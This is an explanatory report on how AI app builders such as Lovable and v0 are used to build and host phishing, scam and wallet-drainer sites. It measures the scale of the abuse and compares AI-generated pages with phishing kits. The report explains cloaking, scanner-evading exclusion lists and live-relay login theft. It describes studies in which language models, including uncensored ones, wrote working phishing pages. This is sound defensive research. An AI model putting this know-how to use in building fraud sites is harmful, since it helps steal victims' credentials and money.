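# Preventing AI app builders from mass-producing phishing and scam sites

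## What are AI app builders, and what does a fraudulent site need to work?

An AI app builder ("builder" from here on) is an online service that writes a website or app from a request in ordinary language and usually publishes it. Well-known examples are Lovable, Replit and v0, which is made by the web hosting company Vercel. Customers use builders to make online shops, booking pages, office tools and prototypes without having to program. Fraudsters use them to make imitation bank login pages and fake shops. Which company could stop such a site, and when, depends on which company handles each step between the typed request and the visitor's browser.

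### From a request to a public address

In a worked example Lovable provides for its customers, the user asks for a tool to manage clients, deals and invoices. A language model writes the code, and a preview runs in the editor, where the user can try the app and ask for changes. When the user asks for somewhere to keep clients' names, email addresses and phone numbers, Lovable creates database tables. Further requests add a login page and a field for uploading contracts. Server functions, small programs that run on the host's machines rather than in the visitor's browser, can email the owner whenever a new record comes in. To take payments through the payment firm Stripe, the user asks for the connection and supplies a secret key, the code that identifies the user's Stripe account. By default, Lovable switches on this whole backend as soon as a request needs it, without asking the user.

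Publishing takes two more clicks. Lovable puts a copy of the project on its servers and suggests a platform subdomain, a free address under the builder's own domain, which here ends in lovable.app. The site comes with HTTPS, the encrypted connection that browsers often mark with a padlock, but the padlock doesn't mean that whoever runs the site is honest. The owner decides whether the site is open to anyone with the link or only to invited people. Later edits don't appear on the live site until the owner publishes again, so a check at publication has to run each time.

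When the publishing dialog opens, Lovable automatically checks the app's own security, looking for database access rules that might let outsiders in and for unsafe software packages. A phishing page with a well-configured database would pass. Lovable screens for fraud separately, using detection it introduced in July 2025, according to *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing*, a report from the email security firm Proofpoint.

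v0 follows much the same route. Vercel's *Quickstart* leads the user from a description to a working app, then to databases from outside suppliers and payments through Stripe. Vercel's *Deployments*, a guide updated in November 2026, separates previews, each with its own address, from the production version, which keeps one stable public address. That address ends in vercel.app unless the owner chooses a custom domain, meaning a name of the owner's own such as a shop might print on its bags.

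When a site uses a custom domain, the AI app builder can take on more of the work of running it. On paid plans, Lovable will sell and register the domain name and run its DNS, the directory that tells browsers which server to contact. Lovable also arranges the certificate that HTTPS requires. A customer who bought a name elsewhere can point it at a Lovable project. Once a custom domain becomes the project's primary address, the lovable.app address forwards visitors to it, and complaints about either address concern the same project.

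### Free plans, private projects and copies

A simple site can cost nothing. Lovable gives free accounts five building credits a day, up to 30 a month, and hosts published pages for free, although the backend uses credits as it runs. Free sites carry a Lovable badge, which paying customers can remove, according to Lovable's *Project Settings*. The cheapest paid plan in Lovable's *Pricing* costs $25 a month and includes custom domains. Vercel's *Plans and Pricing* lists $5 of credits a month and seven messages a day for free v0 users, who can also publish their sites. These limits restrict someone developing a complicated app more than someone who wants one page, because a single long request can produce a complete website, as Proofpoint noted of Lovable.

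Older descriptions of Lovable's privacy rules are out of date. Before 6 November 2025, projects on free plans were public by default, and strangers could copy them. From that date, new projects were visible only to the owner's workspace (the account or team that holds them), and on 22 April 2026 Lovable abolished public projects altogether. These rules cover the code, chat history and unpublished work in the editor. The live site has a separate setting, so a private project can still publish a page that anyone can visit. v0 works in a similar way. Vercel's *Sharing* lists "private" as the default for chats, with unlisted and public as options. Private projects make it harder for fraudsters to copy one another's work, but they also deprive outside investigators of some evidence. Only the owner's workspace and the company can now see the chat that produced a suspicious page and the server functions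 behind its forms.

Remixing means copying another user's project and changing it with a new request. Lovable now lets outsiders remix a project only if its owner has turned on public remixing, which allows anyone with the link to make a copy. The copy includes the code, database structure and server functions, but not stored records, the values of secret keys or any custom domain, and it starts unpublished. If the code contains the address of an outside service, the copy keeps sending requests there until someone changes the address. Investigators may be able to use a shared address to link several copies of a fraudulent site. v0 users can duplicate a chat shared with them or start from a public template. Vercel's staff review templates daily, partly for malicious code, according to Vercel's *Templates*.

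Users can also move their code out of the builder. Lovable can sync a project with a repository (a store of code and its history) on GitHub, GitLab or Bitbucket, and paying customers can download the code. The owner can then run the app on another company's servers. Vultr, a cloud hosting firm, publishes instructions for doing this with v0 projects.

### What the fraud needs besides a page

Besides a page convincing enough to keep visitors, a fraudulent site needs a live address, a lure to bring people to it, a way to collect what they type and send it to the fraudster, and a way to turn that information into money.

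A campaign that Proofpoint examined in June 2025 shows most of these parts. The senders used Zoho Forms, an online form service, to distribute a message about a parcel. The message led to a fake UPS site on a lovable.app address. The site asked for personal details, card numbers and codes from text messages, and passed them straight to a Telegram channel. Proofpoint's account doesn't cover what happened next, but typically someone spends on the card or sells its details to another criminal.

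Lovable hosted the page and supplied its address, and the app forwarded the data. The lure was sent through another company's service, and any spending on the cards would have happened outside both companies' services. A builder can therefore see much of how a fraudulent site operates, but little of how victims are drawn to it or how the stolen data is used.

Few parts of a fraudulent site look criminal on their own. Lovable's tutorial for customers starts with a form that stores names and phone numbers. Vercel's *What is v0?* lists cloning a page from a screenshot among the ordinary uses for designers, and the sample requests in Vercel's *Plans and Pricing* include a login form with a "Forgot Password" link. A phishing page differs from a design exercise mostly in whose name is on it, who put that name there and where the data goes. A filter that reacts only to these common features will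 produce many false positives, meaning legitimate sites or requests flagged as fraudulent.

### Phishing sites, scam sites, wallet drainers and redirectors

A phishing site, such as the UPS page, imitates a trusted organisation to collect passwords, codes, card data or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites* (De la Hoz, 2025) describes copies of several brands' sign-in pages that attackers made with v0. One imitated a customer of Okta, which sells login systems. The attackers kept the stolen logos on Vercel's servers too. De la Hoz explains that fraudsters sometimes put everything on one trusted platform because files scattered across known-malicious servers would help defenders spot the page. Vercel restricted access to the sites that Okta identified.

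A scam site uses a false offer to take money or data, and it need not imitate anyone. For example, a shop with an invented name might take orders for cheap trainers and ship nothing. Fake investment schemes are also scams of this kind, and Proofpoint found investment scams behind Lovable links in text messages. Software that looks for stolen logos has nothing to match on an invented shop. The shop's pages may be indistinguishable from a real shop's until customers complain.

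A wallet drainer is a site that persuades visitors to connect a cryptocurrency wallet and approve a transaction that empties it. In another campaign from June 2025, emails led to a Lovable page imitating Aave, a service for lending and borrowing cryptocurrency. That page forwarded visitors to a second imitation on a different domain, which asked them to connect their wallets. Proofpoint judged that the attackers probably aimed to steal from those wallets. Lovable would not have found the wallet connection by inspecting its own page, because it was on the second site.

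The Lovable page in the Aave case was a redirector, a harmless-looking page that forwards victims to a fraudulent site elsewhere. Redirectors often take the form of a fake captcha, the puzzle that is supposed to tell people from machines. Trend Micro, a security company, found fake captchas on Lovable, Vercel and Netlify, another web host. The captcha makes the visit feel routine to a person, and an automated scanner that stops there never reaches the form that steals passwords. Showing harmless content to scanners and the fraudulent page to victims is called cloaking, and it is a large part of why a scan of one address can find nothing wrong.

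Some phishing sites also need a live connection to the organisation they imitate. Many accounts now require a one-time code after the password, and the code may expire before a thief who only records it can use it. Live relay, which specialists call adversary-in-the-middle phishing, removes this delay. When the victim types a password into a fake Microsoft page, software behind the page immediately passes it to the real Microsoft. When Microsoft asks for the code, the fake page requests it from the victim, and the software forwards it while it is still valid. Microsoft then returns a session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps a browser signed in, and the offender saves it.

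A phishing kit is a ready-made package of pages and scripts that an offender installs to run a phishing site. Phishing-as-a-service is a kit rented with hosting, updates and support. One example is Tycoon, the relay service used in several campaigns that Proofpoint followed. In those campaigns, the Lovable page held a captcha and a redirect, while Tycoon carried out the theft. De la Hoz recommends login methods that cryptographically tie the user's device to the genuine domain, so that the device will not sign in anywhere else. Okta sells one such method, but the reasoning applies equally to passkeys from other suppliers. These methods protect logins but do not help someone who types a card number into a fake parcel page.

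### Who can intervene, and what each can see

Several companies handle some part of a fraudulent site, and they usually see different evidence. The model provider in the table below is the company that runs the language model an app builder uses.

| Role | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests and code that pass through its model | Refuse a request, restrict a customer |
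| Builder | The chat, the code and the user's account | Refuse a request, delete a project, close an account |
| Host | The live files, the traffic and abuse complaints | Scan a site, take it offline |
| Registrar (a company that sells domain names) | The name, the buyer's contact and payment details | Suspend the name |
| Certificate issuer | The name and proof that the applicant controls it | Decline or revoke the certificate |
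| Blocklist operator | Reported addresses and whatever its scanners retrieve | Have browsers and mail filters warn or block |
| Payment firm | The merchant's account, payments and disputes | Hold money, close the account |

Their options differ in timing. Generation-time refusal means declining or blocking a request before the site is written. A publish-time scan automatically checks the finished site before or as it goes live. Hosting-layer monitoring keeps checking live sites, their traffic and the accounts behind them. In a takedown, the host, builder or registrar removes a live site. A blocklist, which is a list of dangerous addresses, leaves the site running and protects only people whose browser or mail filter uses it.

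A platform subdomain weakens some of these controls. Nobody registers an individual lovable.app address with a registrar, so the registrar could act only against lovable.app itself, which would affect every legitimate site under it. Blocklist operators likewise have to list such addresses one by one to avoid blocking legitimate sites. A fraudulent site on a subdomain also benefits from the platform's reputation, which Trend Micro lists among the things that attract attackers, along with free hosting and ease of use.

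One company may fill several of the roles in the table. Vercel writes the site through v0, hosts it and sells domain names. Publishing from v0 creates the same kind of deployment as any other Vercel project. In principle, Vercel can compare the chat with the live page and the account's history. Lovable is in a similar position when a customer buys a domain through it, but it also lets business customers publish to Databricks, a data platform that then supplies the address and controls who may open the app. In a setup Vultr describes, v0 writes the code, Vultr hosts it and Let's Encrypt, a free certificate issuer, provides the certificate. Vercel may still hold the chat that produced such a site, but Vultr would have to take the site offline.

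Offenders can also use these divisions. When one tool or host shuts them out, they move to another, which is called displacement. Some hosts seek these customers by selling bulletproof hosting, which comes with a promise to ignore or evade abuse complaints.

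## How much phishing and fraud is being built on these platforms?

There is no complete public count of the fraudulent sites that AI app builders write or host. Partial counts from 2025 and 2026 range from a few dozen sites to tens of thousands of addresses a month, mostly because investigators counted different things. Reports of abuse grew fast during 2025, but it is much harder to establish how much abuse there is relative to all phishing, or to the legitimate sites on the same platforms.

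### One campaign on Lovable

The measured size of a campaign depends heavily on what is counted, as with the fake UPS site on Lovable that sent victims' card details to Telegram. Proofpoint first saw the site on 15 June 2025. Its operators sent nearly 3,500 messages, some with a link in the text and others with an attached web page that contained the link. Some links opened the fake site directly, while others opened another Lovable page that forwarded visitors to it.

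The operators had based the site on a Lovable project called "ups-flow-harvester". Free projects were still public then, so a newcomer could remix it, ask in the chat for another company's branding, and substitute their own Telegram details. Lovable removed the project after Proofpoint reported it, but Proofpoint doesn't say how many copies people had already made or how many cards were stolen.

The campaign therefore amounts to one template, at least two Lovable addresses, nearly 3,500 messages and an unknown number of victims.

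### Addresses, sites and reports

The most often repeated figure comes from Proofpoint, which from February 2025 flagged tens of thousands of Lovable URLs as threats each month in the email it handles. One site can have many URLs, because a sender can give every recipient a slightly different link. The total also includes pages that spread malware, such as a fake invoice download that targeted German speakers in July 2025. The number of separate phishing sites was therefore probably much smaller.

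Trend Micro counted only sites with a fake captcha. In 2025 it found 52 on Vercel, 43 on Lovable and 3 on Netlify, with activity rising sharply from February to April and again in August. The Lovable figure is a minimum because it excludes phishing sites without a fake captcha, such as the fake UPS site. Evidence from Lovable suggests a number in between. Its staff matched Proofpoint's reports to a group of phishing sites they had already found, and took down hundreds of domains in the same week.

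Proofpoint's figure has also been misreported. Security MEA's *Cybercriminals Exploit AI Website Creation App For Phishing*, a trade-press account of the same research, puts the monthly total at "hundreds of thousands", about ten times what Proofpoint published. KELA's *Vibe Coding* (2026), an article from a firm that monitors criminal forums, gives the original figure, but it was more than a year old by then. Proofpoint collected most of its data before Lovable introduced fraud screening in July 2025, so the figure can't show how much abuse gets past the screening now.

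The number of messages is a better guide than the number of sites to how many people a campaign could have reached, because each campaign here needed only a page or two. The largest that Proofpoint describes on Lovable, in February 2025, involved hundreds of thousands of messages about shared files and affected more than 5,000 organisations. "Affected" appears to mean that employees received the messages; Proofpoint doesn't report how many gave up a password. A campaign imitating the lending service Aave involved nearly 10,000 messages, and the UPS campaign was small by comparison.

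The clearest evidence of growth comes from Netcraft, a company that finds phishing sites and gets them taken down. Its *How the Rise of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Introduced a New Phishing Shortcut* describes a builder that received fewer than 250 reports in January 2025 and more than 4,000 in October. On another platform, attacks involving AI tools rose over about a year from roughly 10 a month to more than 1,500 in March 2026. Netcraft names neither platform.

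Several things could contribute to these steep increases. Two people may report the same site, and some reports are mistaken. Builders gained customers quickly over the same period, so abuse would have grown even if the proportion of dishonest customers had stayed the same. The platform with 1,500 attacks uses a free Netcraft service for passing on reports. If it joined during the year, part of the increase may only reflect better reporting, though that probably doesn't explain all of a 150-fold rise.

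Judging whether a builder has an unusual problem requires knowing how many legitimate sites it hosts. Four thousand reports a month would be alarming at a builder with 50,000 live sites, but at one with ten million they would involve at most 0.04% of sites. Neither Netcraft nor Proofpoint compares its count with such a total.

Gen, the company behind Norton antivirus software, has the broadest count of sites. Rubín, Kramár and Zíka (2025), in *VibeScams*, reported that Gen blocked about 140,000 different AI-generated sites between January and August 2025, or roughly 580 a day. They investigated 40 builders and contacted 12 because of the volume of malicious sites they found there. Over the same months, Gen protected nearly 190,000 users from the blocked sites, or fewer than 1.5 users per site. Most of the sites can have reached only a few of Gen's customers, though people without its software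 may also have visited them.

The 140,000 sites may include many that no AI wrote. Rubín and colleagues list one sample address on Replit but more on Webflow, Squarespace, Elementor and Odoo, which let people design websites by hand long before they added AI. The article doesn't explain how Gen decided that AI had produced a page. If an address on one of these services was enough, the total measures abuse of website builders in general.

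Most of these figures come from companies that sell protection. Proofpoint filters email, Gen sells antivirus software, and Netcraft and KELA sell services to companies whose brands fraudsters copy. A firm that found little abuse of app builders would have had less reason to publish its findings. The published cases are still credible, because Proofpoint and Gen both list addresses that others can check, and Lovable confirmed part of Proofpoint's findings. The monthly totals are less certain because outsiders can't reproduce them.

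### Writing a site, hosting it or passing visitors on

Reports of "AI-built phishing" often lump together three uses of a platform: writing the fraudulent site, only hosting a site made elsewhere, and only redirecting visitors to another site.

The sign-in pages that De la Hoz described in July 2025 belong to the first group, because attackers used v0 to write them. Okta told reporters that it had not previously seen criminals use generative AI to make the phishing site itself, as opposed to the email that leads to it, according to Axios' *Hackers abuse generative AI tool to create phishing sites in 30 seconds*. Over the following weeks, Okta's researchers saw attackers use v0 to imitate other technology companies. Okta gave no total, and at that point had no evidence that the pages had captured anyone's login. Researchers at Okta, Proofpoint and Netcraft also generated test pages, but such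 tests measure how easily a builder can be misused, not how often criminals misuse it.

During the same investigation, Okta found phishing sites on Vercel that imitated Microsoft 365 and cryptocurrency companies. It reported these as abuse of Vercel's hosting and did not attribute them to v0. Kaseya's later report, *The Vercel incident and the phishing campaigns already hiding in plain sight*, covers three campaigns that collected passwords on free vercel.app addresses. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Kaseya's email filter blocked more than 6,283 messages from these campaigns at over 2,030 organisations. An offender can upload a page from an ordinary phishing kit to a vercel.app address, so the address alone is not evidence that AI wrote the page.

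*Steal Smarter, Not Harder* (DeHarty, 2026), an article from Cofense, another email security firm, does not make this distinction. It reports that abuse of Vercel rose significantly from 2022 to 2026 and presents v0 as the driving force, but gives no totals. Vercel launched v0 only in 2023, so the tool can't explain the start of that rise.

DeHarty's cases are more informative than the trend. In one group of campaigns, a supposed recruiter for Nike, Adidas, Ferrari or Louis Vuitton sends the target a link to book an interview. The link leads to a calendar page and then to a fake Facebook or Google login. Another site copies Spotify's sign-in page, takes the password and sends the visitor to a form for card details. DeHarty attributes the job pages to v0 but doesn't explain how Cofense distinguished them from pages coded by hand and uploaded.

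Some of the largest figures involve redirectors. In the February 2025 Tycoon campaign that reached more than 5,000 organisations, Lovable hosted only the captcha and the redirect. All 98 pages in Trend Micro's count were also redirectors. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two more in May 2025 that attackers had made with an AI website builder. Both linked to password-stealing sites that the attackers ran themselves.

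A single case can involve all three activities, since the app builder may well have written the captcha or coupon page. But a campaign can "use Lovable" without Lovable's model writing a fake login page or stolen passwords passing through Lovable's servers. Neither appears to have happened in the largest campaign recorded on Lovable.

### Sites on other domains

Counts based on platform subdomains also miss sites made with an AI app builder but published on other domains. KELA found several such pages, built with Lovable, that imitated a government agency to steal personal information. The attackers had put them on newly registered domains that resembled the agency's own. KELA linked the pages to Lovable because the attackers had forgotten to replace Lovable's logo in the favicon, the small icon in the browser tab.

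If the offenders had changed the icon, an outside investigator might have had no evidence to work from. Wood says that without a platform subdomain, an AI-generated site can look like any other. Netcraft has identified some cryptocurrency phishing pages because parts of the conversation with the AI were left in the published site, including, in some cases, the model's warnings about the risks of phishing. These methods work only when an offender is careless, so nobody can estimate how many others they miss.

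Focusing on Lovable and Vercel misses abuse of other platforms. *Corporate phishing technique uses popular AI web development platform* (Davison, 2026) reported that the security firm Kaspersky had found attackers misusing EdgeOne Pages, a service from the Chinese company Tencent for creating and hosting web applications. Kaspersky had earlier described similar attacks using apps generated by Bubble. If attackers spread their sites across more platforms, the count for any one platform could fall while the total rose.

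### How builders compare with free hosting as a whole

Interisle, a consulting group that studies the resources criminals use online, provides the best available measure of the wider market. It collects phishing reports from several feeds and publishes the results through its Cybercrime Information Center. The center's *Phishing Activity in Hosting Networks (ASNs)* explains that a single phishing campaign may use many URLs, so Interisle applies rules to the reports before it counts attacks. In the year to April 2026, it counted 4.25 million attacks from about 7.3 million reports.

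The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* separately counts attacks that used a "subdomain reseller", a company that gives customers free or cheap sites under its own domain. These attacks rose from 202,585 in the year to April 2025 to 432,990 in the year to April 2026. The total number of phishing attacks also more than doubled, from 1,963,390 to 4,251,720, so the share on these subdomains barely changed, from 10.3% to 10.2%.

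The annual totals hide large swings between quarters. The table's quarterly figures, for the period up to January 2026 and the two quarters after it, come from the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity*. The shares are calculated from those figures.

| Quarter | Attacks on free or cheap subdomains | All phishing attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 94,205 | 1,298,579 | 7.3% |
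| November 2025 to January 2026 | 163,341 | 1,206,064 | 13.5% |
| February to April 2026 | 95,769 | 1,028,332 | 9.3% |
| May to July 2026 | 102,947 | 1,450,117 | 7.1% |

Abuse of free hosting rose 73% between the first two quarters, but three months later it was almost back to its starting level. In the newest quarter, attacks hosted on these subdomains grew by about 7%, while phishing as a whole grew by 41%.

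AI app builders are only part of this category, and Interisle doesn't publish a separate figure for them. *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) lists v0 among the reasons phishers like free hosting accounts, since it can produce near-copies of a brand's pages with working logins. The other reasons it gives apply equally to older services: a trusted domain, a valid HTTPS certificate, and slow detection of disguised scripts at hosts meant for developers. An earlier fall was largely due to less phishing on Google's Blogspot, and Strutt and Piscitello attribute the latest growth to other providers' subdomains.

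Interisle has a broader count that includes malware and spam as well as phishing. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Cybercrime Supply Chain Studies* (2026) reports that the latest study, published in October 2026, found more than 1.1 million subdomain hostnames used by attackers. That was 67% more than a year earlier, but the 2024 study had already found nearly 1.2 million, before the rise in builder abuse that Proofpoint and Netcraft recorded. Criminals were therefore using free subdomains on this scale without the current builders. Some of the study's sponsors, such as DomainTools, sell security data, although Interisle does not itself sell protection against these sites.

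Free hosting's annual share of phishing stayed at about a tenth, but it should have risen if builders had drawn a large part of all phishing there. Builders may still have replaced older free hosts within that tenth, which would be consistent with Blogspot's decline. Offenders may also have used builders to make many of the sites on domains they bought themselves. Interisle judged that criminals had registered about three quarters of the reported phishing domains specifically for phishing, but its data don't include what software was used to make the pages on them.

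The builder with more than 4,000 reports a month seems to host a lot of phishing for one company, but only a small part of phishing overall. In the year to April 2026, Interisle counted an average of about 36,000 attacks a month on free or cheap subdomains and 354,000 across all phishing. If every report to that builder had been a separate attack as Interisle counts them, the builder would have accounted for about 11% of the smaller total and 1% of the larger. The real shares are probably lower because reports overlap.

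Malwarebytes' *Criminals are using AI website builders to clone major brands* (2026) cites an analysis of AI-assisted phishing in which website generators featured in roughly 40% of the abuse observed, compared with 30% for AI writing tools and about 11% for chatbots. Because the analysis covered only AI-assisted phishing, the 40% figure is not the builders' share of all phishing sites.

### Scam sites that imitate no brand

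The evidence is thinnest for fake shops and investment schemes with invented names. Nearly half of the sites in Gen's count imitated familiar login pages such as Microsoft's or Amazon's. About a quarter concerned cryptocurrency, but Rubín and colleagues grouped copies of real exchanges with investment scams. The rest were general scams and other malicious pages, including a German-language tech-support scam. The share that imitated no brand could therefore be anywhere from very little to about half. Proofpoint also doesn't say how many investment scams it found behind Lovable links.

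Older figures from Netcraft's *Scam Sites at Scale* cover more types of fraud, but they count sites with AI-written text rather than sites made with app builders. The report describes such text on fake shops, unlicensed pharmacies and investment sites as well as in phishing. Netcraft found it on 165 domains a day at the start of January 2024 and 450 a day at the end of July, and linked the July increase to one offender. The figures don't show whether AI also wrote the sites' code or whether a builder hosted them.

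Netcraft gave a larger and more recent total in 2025, when it said it had identified 100,000 AI-generated websites that impersonated almost 200 brands, according to *AI makes it easier to code websites including ones that scam consumers* (McCarty Carino, 2026). That total excludes scam sites that don't impersonate a brand, such as shops with invented names.

This gap will probably persist because of how investigators find fraudulent sites. Banks, parcel companies and software firms pay specialists to search the web for copies of their pages, but an invented shop doesn't copy a company that would pay for such a search. Its customers may complain to their card company and never learn which app builder made the site.

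## How do AI-generated phishing sites compare with phishing kits?

Long before AI app builders existed, fraudsters who couldn't program could put up fake login pages by installing phishing kits. In tests published in 2026, real kits worked more often than the average AI-generated page, but pages from the strongest models worked more often than the kits. Kits also share a lot of code, which helps defenders recognise them, but defenders may not be able to recognise pages that an AI writes on request in the same way.

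### What a kit contains

A phishing kit combines page templates that imitate an organisation's site, a filter that controls which visitors see them, and scripts that send the offender whatever victims type. The offender copies the files to a web server and enters where the stolen data should be sent.

*There is No Free Phish* (Cova, Kruegel and Vigna, 2008) examined 503 phishing kits, 353 from sites that gave them away and 150 from live phishing sites whose operators had left the files exposed. Nearly all of the kits sent stolen data by email, and users could set the destination by changing one line of code. In 129 of the free kits and 61 of those from live sites, a back door disguised in the code sent a copy to a second address, probably the kit author's, so the author could collect passwords while novices took the risk of running the sites.

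In *PhishEye* (2016), Han, Kheir and Balzarotti let attackers install phishing kits on a honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable server, while the researchers' software replaced victims' details with random data. Over five months, 471 attackers installed 474 kits. Only 127 kits received any victims, and 215 of the 2,468 people who reached them (9%) submitted data. A kit drew victims for about eight days on average. Kits still usually sent stolen data by email, and attackers seemed to treat them as disposable, installing many and moving on.

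### How much kits copy from one another

*An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large study of phishing kits. It covers 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023. Of these, 732 came from a security company's daily feed of phishing sites and 589 from a public collection, with 21 in both. The kits covered 23 languages, and their targets included banks, cloud services, credit unions and parcel companies.

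Many of these kits had filters meant to hide the fraudulent page from investigators. In 600 kits (46.1%), the filter checked the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, against a list of addresses to block. The lists covered search engines, security companies, universities and VPN services, because automated scanners and researchers often connect from these. In 312 kits, the filter looked up the name of the visitor's internet provider. But 284 kits (21.8%) had no evasion methods and would have shown the fraudulent page to any scanner that visited.

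Offenders seem to have copied the exclusion lists without much thought. Ousat and colleagues found the same set of filter files, with the same names, in 126 kits. Google's addresses appeared in 412 kits, but an internet provider called Tri-County Communications Cooperative appeared in 440, with only two addresses listed. Hundreds of offenders are unlikely to have independently chosen to block those two addresses.

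The researchers also mapped how the parts of each kit's PHP code connected, and grouped kits with similar maps. PHP is a common web programming language that handles most of a kit's work on the server. They found 276 kits (21%) with identical structures. The largest group contained 17 kits, found between November 2022 and February 2023, that imitated banks including Wells Fargo and Bank of America. All 17 used the same code to email stolen data, but they differed in the destination addresses, the messages shown to victims and a few added or missing pages. Those differences could mislead a detector that compares screenshots, but would have much less effect on one that compares code.

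Merlo, Margier and colleagues (2022) reported even more copying in *Phishing Kits Source Code Similarity Distribution*. Of the 20,871 kits they analysed, 90% shared at least 90% of their source code with at least one other kit. This is consistent with the 21%, because they allowed small differences and had a much larger collection in which to find a match. Because kits share so much code, a defender who has analysed one can recognise many sites. Venturi, Colajanni and colleagues had this use in mind in *Classification of Web Phishing Kits for early detection by platform providers* (2022), although what hosts can detect in practice is a separate question.

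Where a kit sends stolen data gives investigators another lead. Ousat and colleagues extracted 456 email accounts from the kits, most often at Gmail, and 353 access tokens for Telegram bots, which are automated accounts that a program can send messages through. They write that most kits abuse messaging services this way, but they found Telegram tokens in 43% of the kits from the daily feed and about 10% of those from the public collection.

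Because the tokens were in the code, the researchers could query the bots. Over 101 days they retrieved 8,635 messages, including details of 370 credit cards and 425 SMS verification codes. They passed the data to a major card issuer and later received confirmation that the issuers had cancelled the active cards and notified the cardholders. Telegram's abuse department had not answered their reports by the time they submitted the paper. The fake UPS site on Lovable also sent its data to Telegram, so sites built with AI tools can leave this kind of evidence too.

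These figures cover only kits that someone managed to collect. They probably under-represent the most careful offenders, because a kit with a good filter and no leftover files is hard to find.

### How often generated pages work

Researchers have shown that language models can write the parts of a phishing page. In *From Chatbots to PhishBots?* (2023), for example, Roy, Thota and colleagues had commercial chatbots produce several types of phishing site. They checked that the requested parts were present, but didn't test whether a page could carry out the theft from start to finish.

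In *PHISHGEN*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 14 models imitate the login pages of Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and Wells Fargo, then ran the pages to see if they worked. Four of the models were commercial, six were open (anyone can download and modify them), and four were "uncensored", meaning that someone had altered an open model so that it would no longer refuse harmful requests. An automated browser opened each page and submitted an invented username and password. The page passed only if the server saved those details. For comparison, the researchers searched 4,409 phishing kits collected between July 2021 and March 2025 and found 64 that imitated the same four brands.

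Of the 28,121 usable pages the models produced, 10,889 (38.7%) completed the whole process, compared with 37 of the 64 kits (57.8%). But three models had higher rates than the kits: GPT-4.1 (89.7%), Llama 4 (79.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (70.9%).

The table compares the kits with the average for all 14 models and with GPT-4.1, the strongest. The GPT-4.1 figures for names, logos and detection are totals calculated from Ji and colleagues' results for each brand.

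| Measure | 64 real kits | All 14 models | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the theft of a login | 57.8% | 38.7% | 89.7% |
| Showed the brand's name | 90.6% | 84.4% | 94.1% |
| Showed a recognisable logo | 42.2% | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| Flagged by a logo-matching detector | 53.1% | 15.5% | 66.8% |

On average, kits were more complete and more faithful to the brand than AI-generated sites, but GPT-4.1's sites beat the kits on every measure an offender would care about except avoiding detection. The average is a poor guide to the threat because ten of the 14 models were open or uncensored, and mostly small, whereas an offender would look for a model that works.

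The total of 64 kits includes 13 that the researchers couldn't verify because they had only a placeholder where the destination for stolen data should be. Without them, the kits' success rate is 37 out of 51, or 73%. That would put Gemini slightly behind the kits, with GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 still ahead. The tests also differed, since a generated page had to save a login to a file, whereas for kits the researchers checked where the data would go.

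The uncensored models answered nearly every request but rarely succeeded with more than 45% of their pages. Ji and colleagues conclude that removing refusals doesn't by itself make a model good at building phishing sites. That seems right for the models they tested, but these were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so we can't infer what a large uncensored model would do.

GPT-5.1, from November 2025, was the newest model in the test, and only about a third of its usable pages worked. It refused more often than the others. Otherwise, it usually wrote a generic login page without the brand's name, and some of its pages forwarded visitors to the real site without capturing anything. Ji and colleagues suggest that this forwarding may suppress harmful behaviour, though they don't claim to know the cause. Weak coding skill is a less likely explanation, since the model is newer than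 GPT-4.1.

### How convincing the pages look

Ji and colleagues also recruited 61 people online to compare screenshots of the generated pages with the real ones, scoring each pair from 1 ("not similar at all") to 5 ("nearly identical"). The mean score was 2.02, or about "slightly similar". GPT-4.1's pages averaged 3.05 and Gemini's 2.94. Pages imitating Wells Fargo, whose login page is the most crowded of the four, scored lowest. Participants based their scores mostly on style and layout, followed by missing or broken logos.

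A page that scored 2 could still fool someone. The participants were judging how closely the copy resembled the genuine page, with both in front of them, whereas a victim sees only the copy and is deciding whether to type in a password. Someone who follows a link about a parcel may have only a vague memory of the courier's website. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking the models than for predicting how many people would fall for their pages.

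The logo problem is also easier to solve outside the experiment. Kits include copies of the real image files, while the models mostly tried to recreate logos in code. The attackers Okta caught using v0 stored the stolen logos on Vercel's servers.

### Saving the stolen data

In the most common failure among the generated pages, the server accepted the login and reported success but saved nothing, so the person filling in the form could not tell that it had failed. This accounted for 7,061 cases, or 41% of all failures. Another 4,028 pages had forms that produced no response when submitted, and 1,931 more failed because the server code crashed, sometimes because it relied on a database that nobody had set up.

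An AI app builder supplies much of what these pages lacked. Lovable, for example, creates the database and connects it to the form, because a legitimate booking page needs to store its customers' details. Netcraft's staff used builders to make two unpublished test pages, one imitating a postal service and the other a streaming service, and both stored the logins that testers entered. Two pages are too few to give a success rate, but the fake UPS site shows that criminals have done this too.

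App builders also let users test a page and ask for repairs. Ji and colleagues assumed an attacker with little programming knowledge who might discard a bad page and generate another but wouldn't edit the code. They regenerated 9,383 pages that looked wrong, but counted pages that looked right and saved no data as failures without regenerating them. Someone using an app builder could notice the empty database and ask the builder to fix it.

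The models are also no longer current, as the newest came out in November 2025 and several of the open ones date from 2024. The 38.7% figure is therefore probably too low for someone using a current builder that allowed the request. The study doesn't measure how often builders would allow such requests, because the researchers used the models directly rather than through a builder with its own filters. They also left out hosting, so a page that passed the test still had no public address or visitors.

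Some frauds can succeed even if the page saves nothing the victim enters. In *GenAI Used For Phishing Websites Impersonating Brazil's Government*, the security company Zscaler describes sites that imitated a state traffic department and the education ministry, offering driving licences and jobs. It concludes that the attackers made them with the AI tools DeepSite and BlackBox. The sites asked for a taxpayer number and looked it up through a service the attackers ran, which returned the victim's own details and made the page more believable. Victims then had to pay a "registration fee" of R$87.40 (about $16) directly to the attackers through Pix, Brazil's instant payment system.

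### What defenders can recognise

Defenders can search for the file names, exclusion lists and functions that phishing kits share, but a page that AI generates on request may contain none of them. The security company Kaspersky points out on its research site, Securelist, that scammers can also use language models to fill hundreds of pages with different text, which makes the pages harder to find by searching for set phrases.

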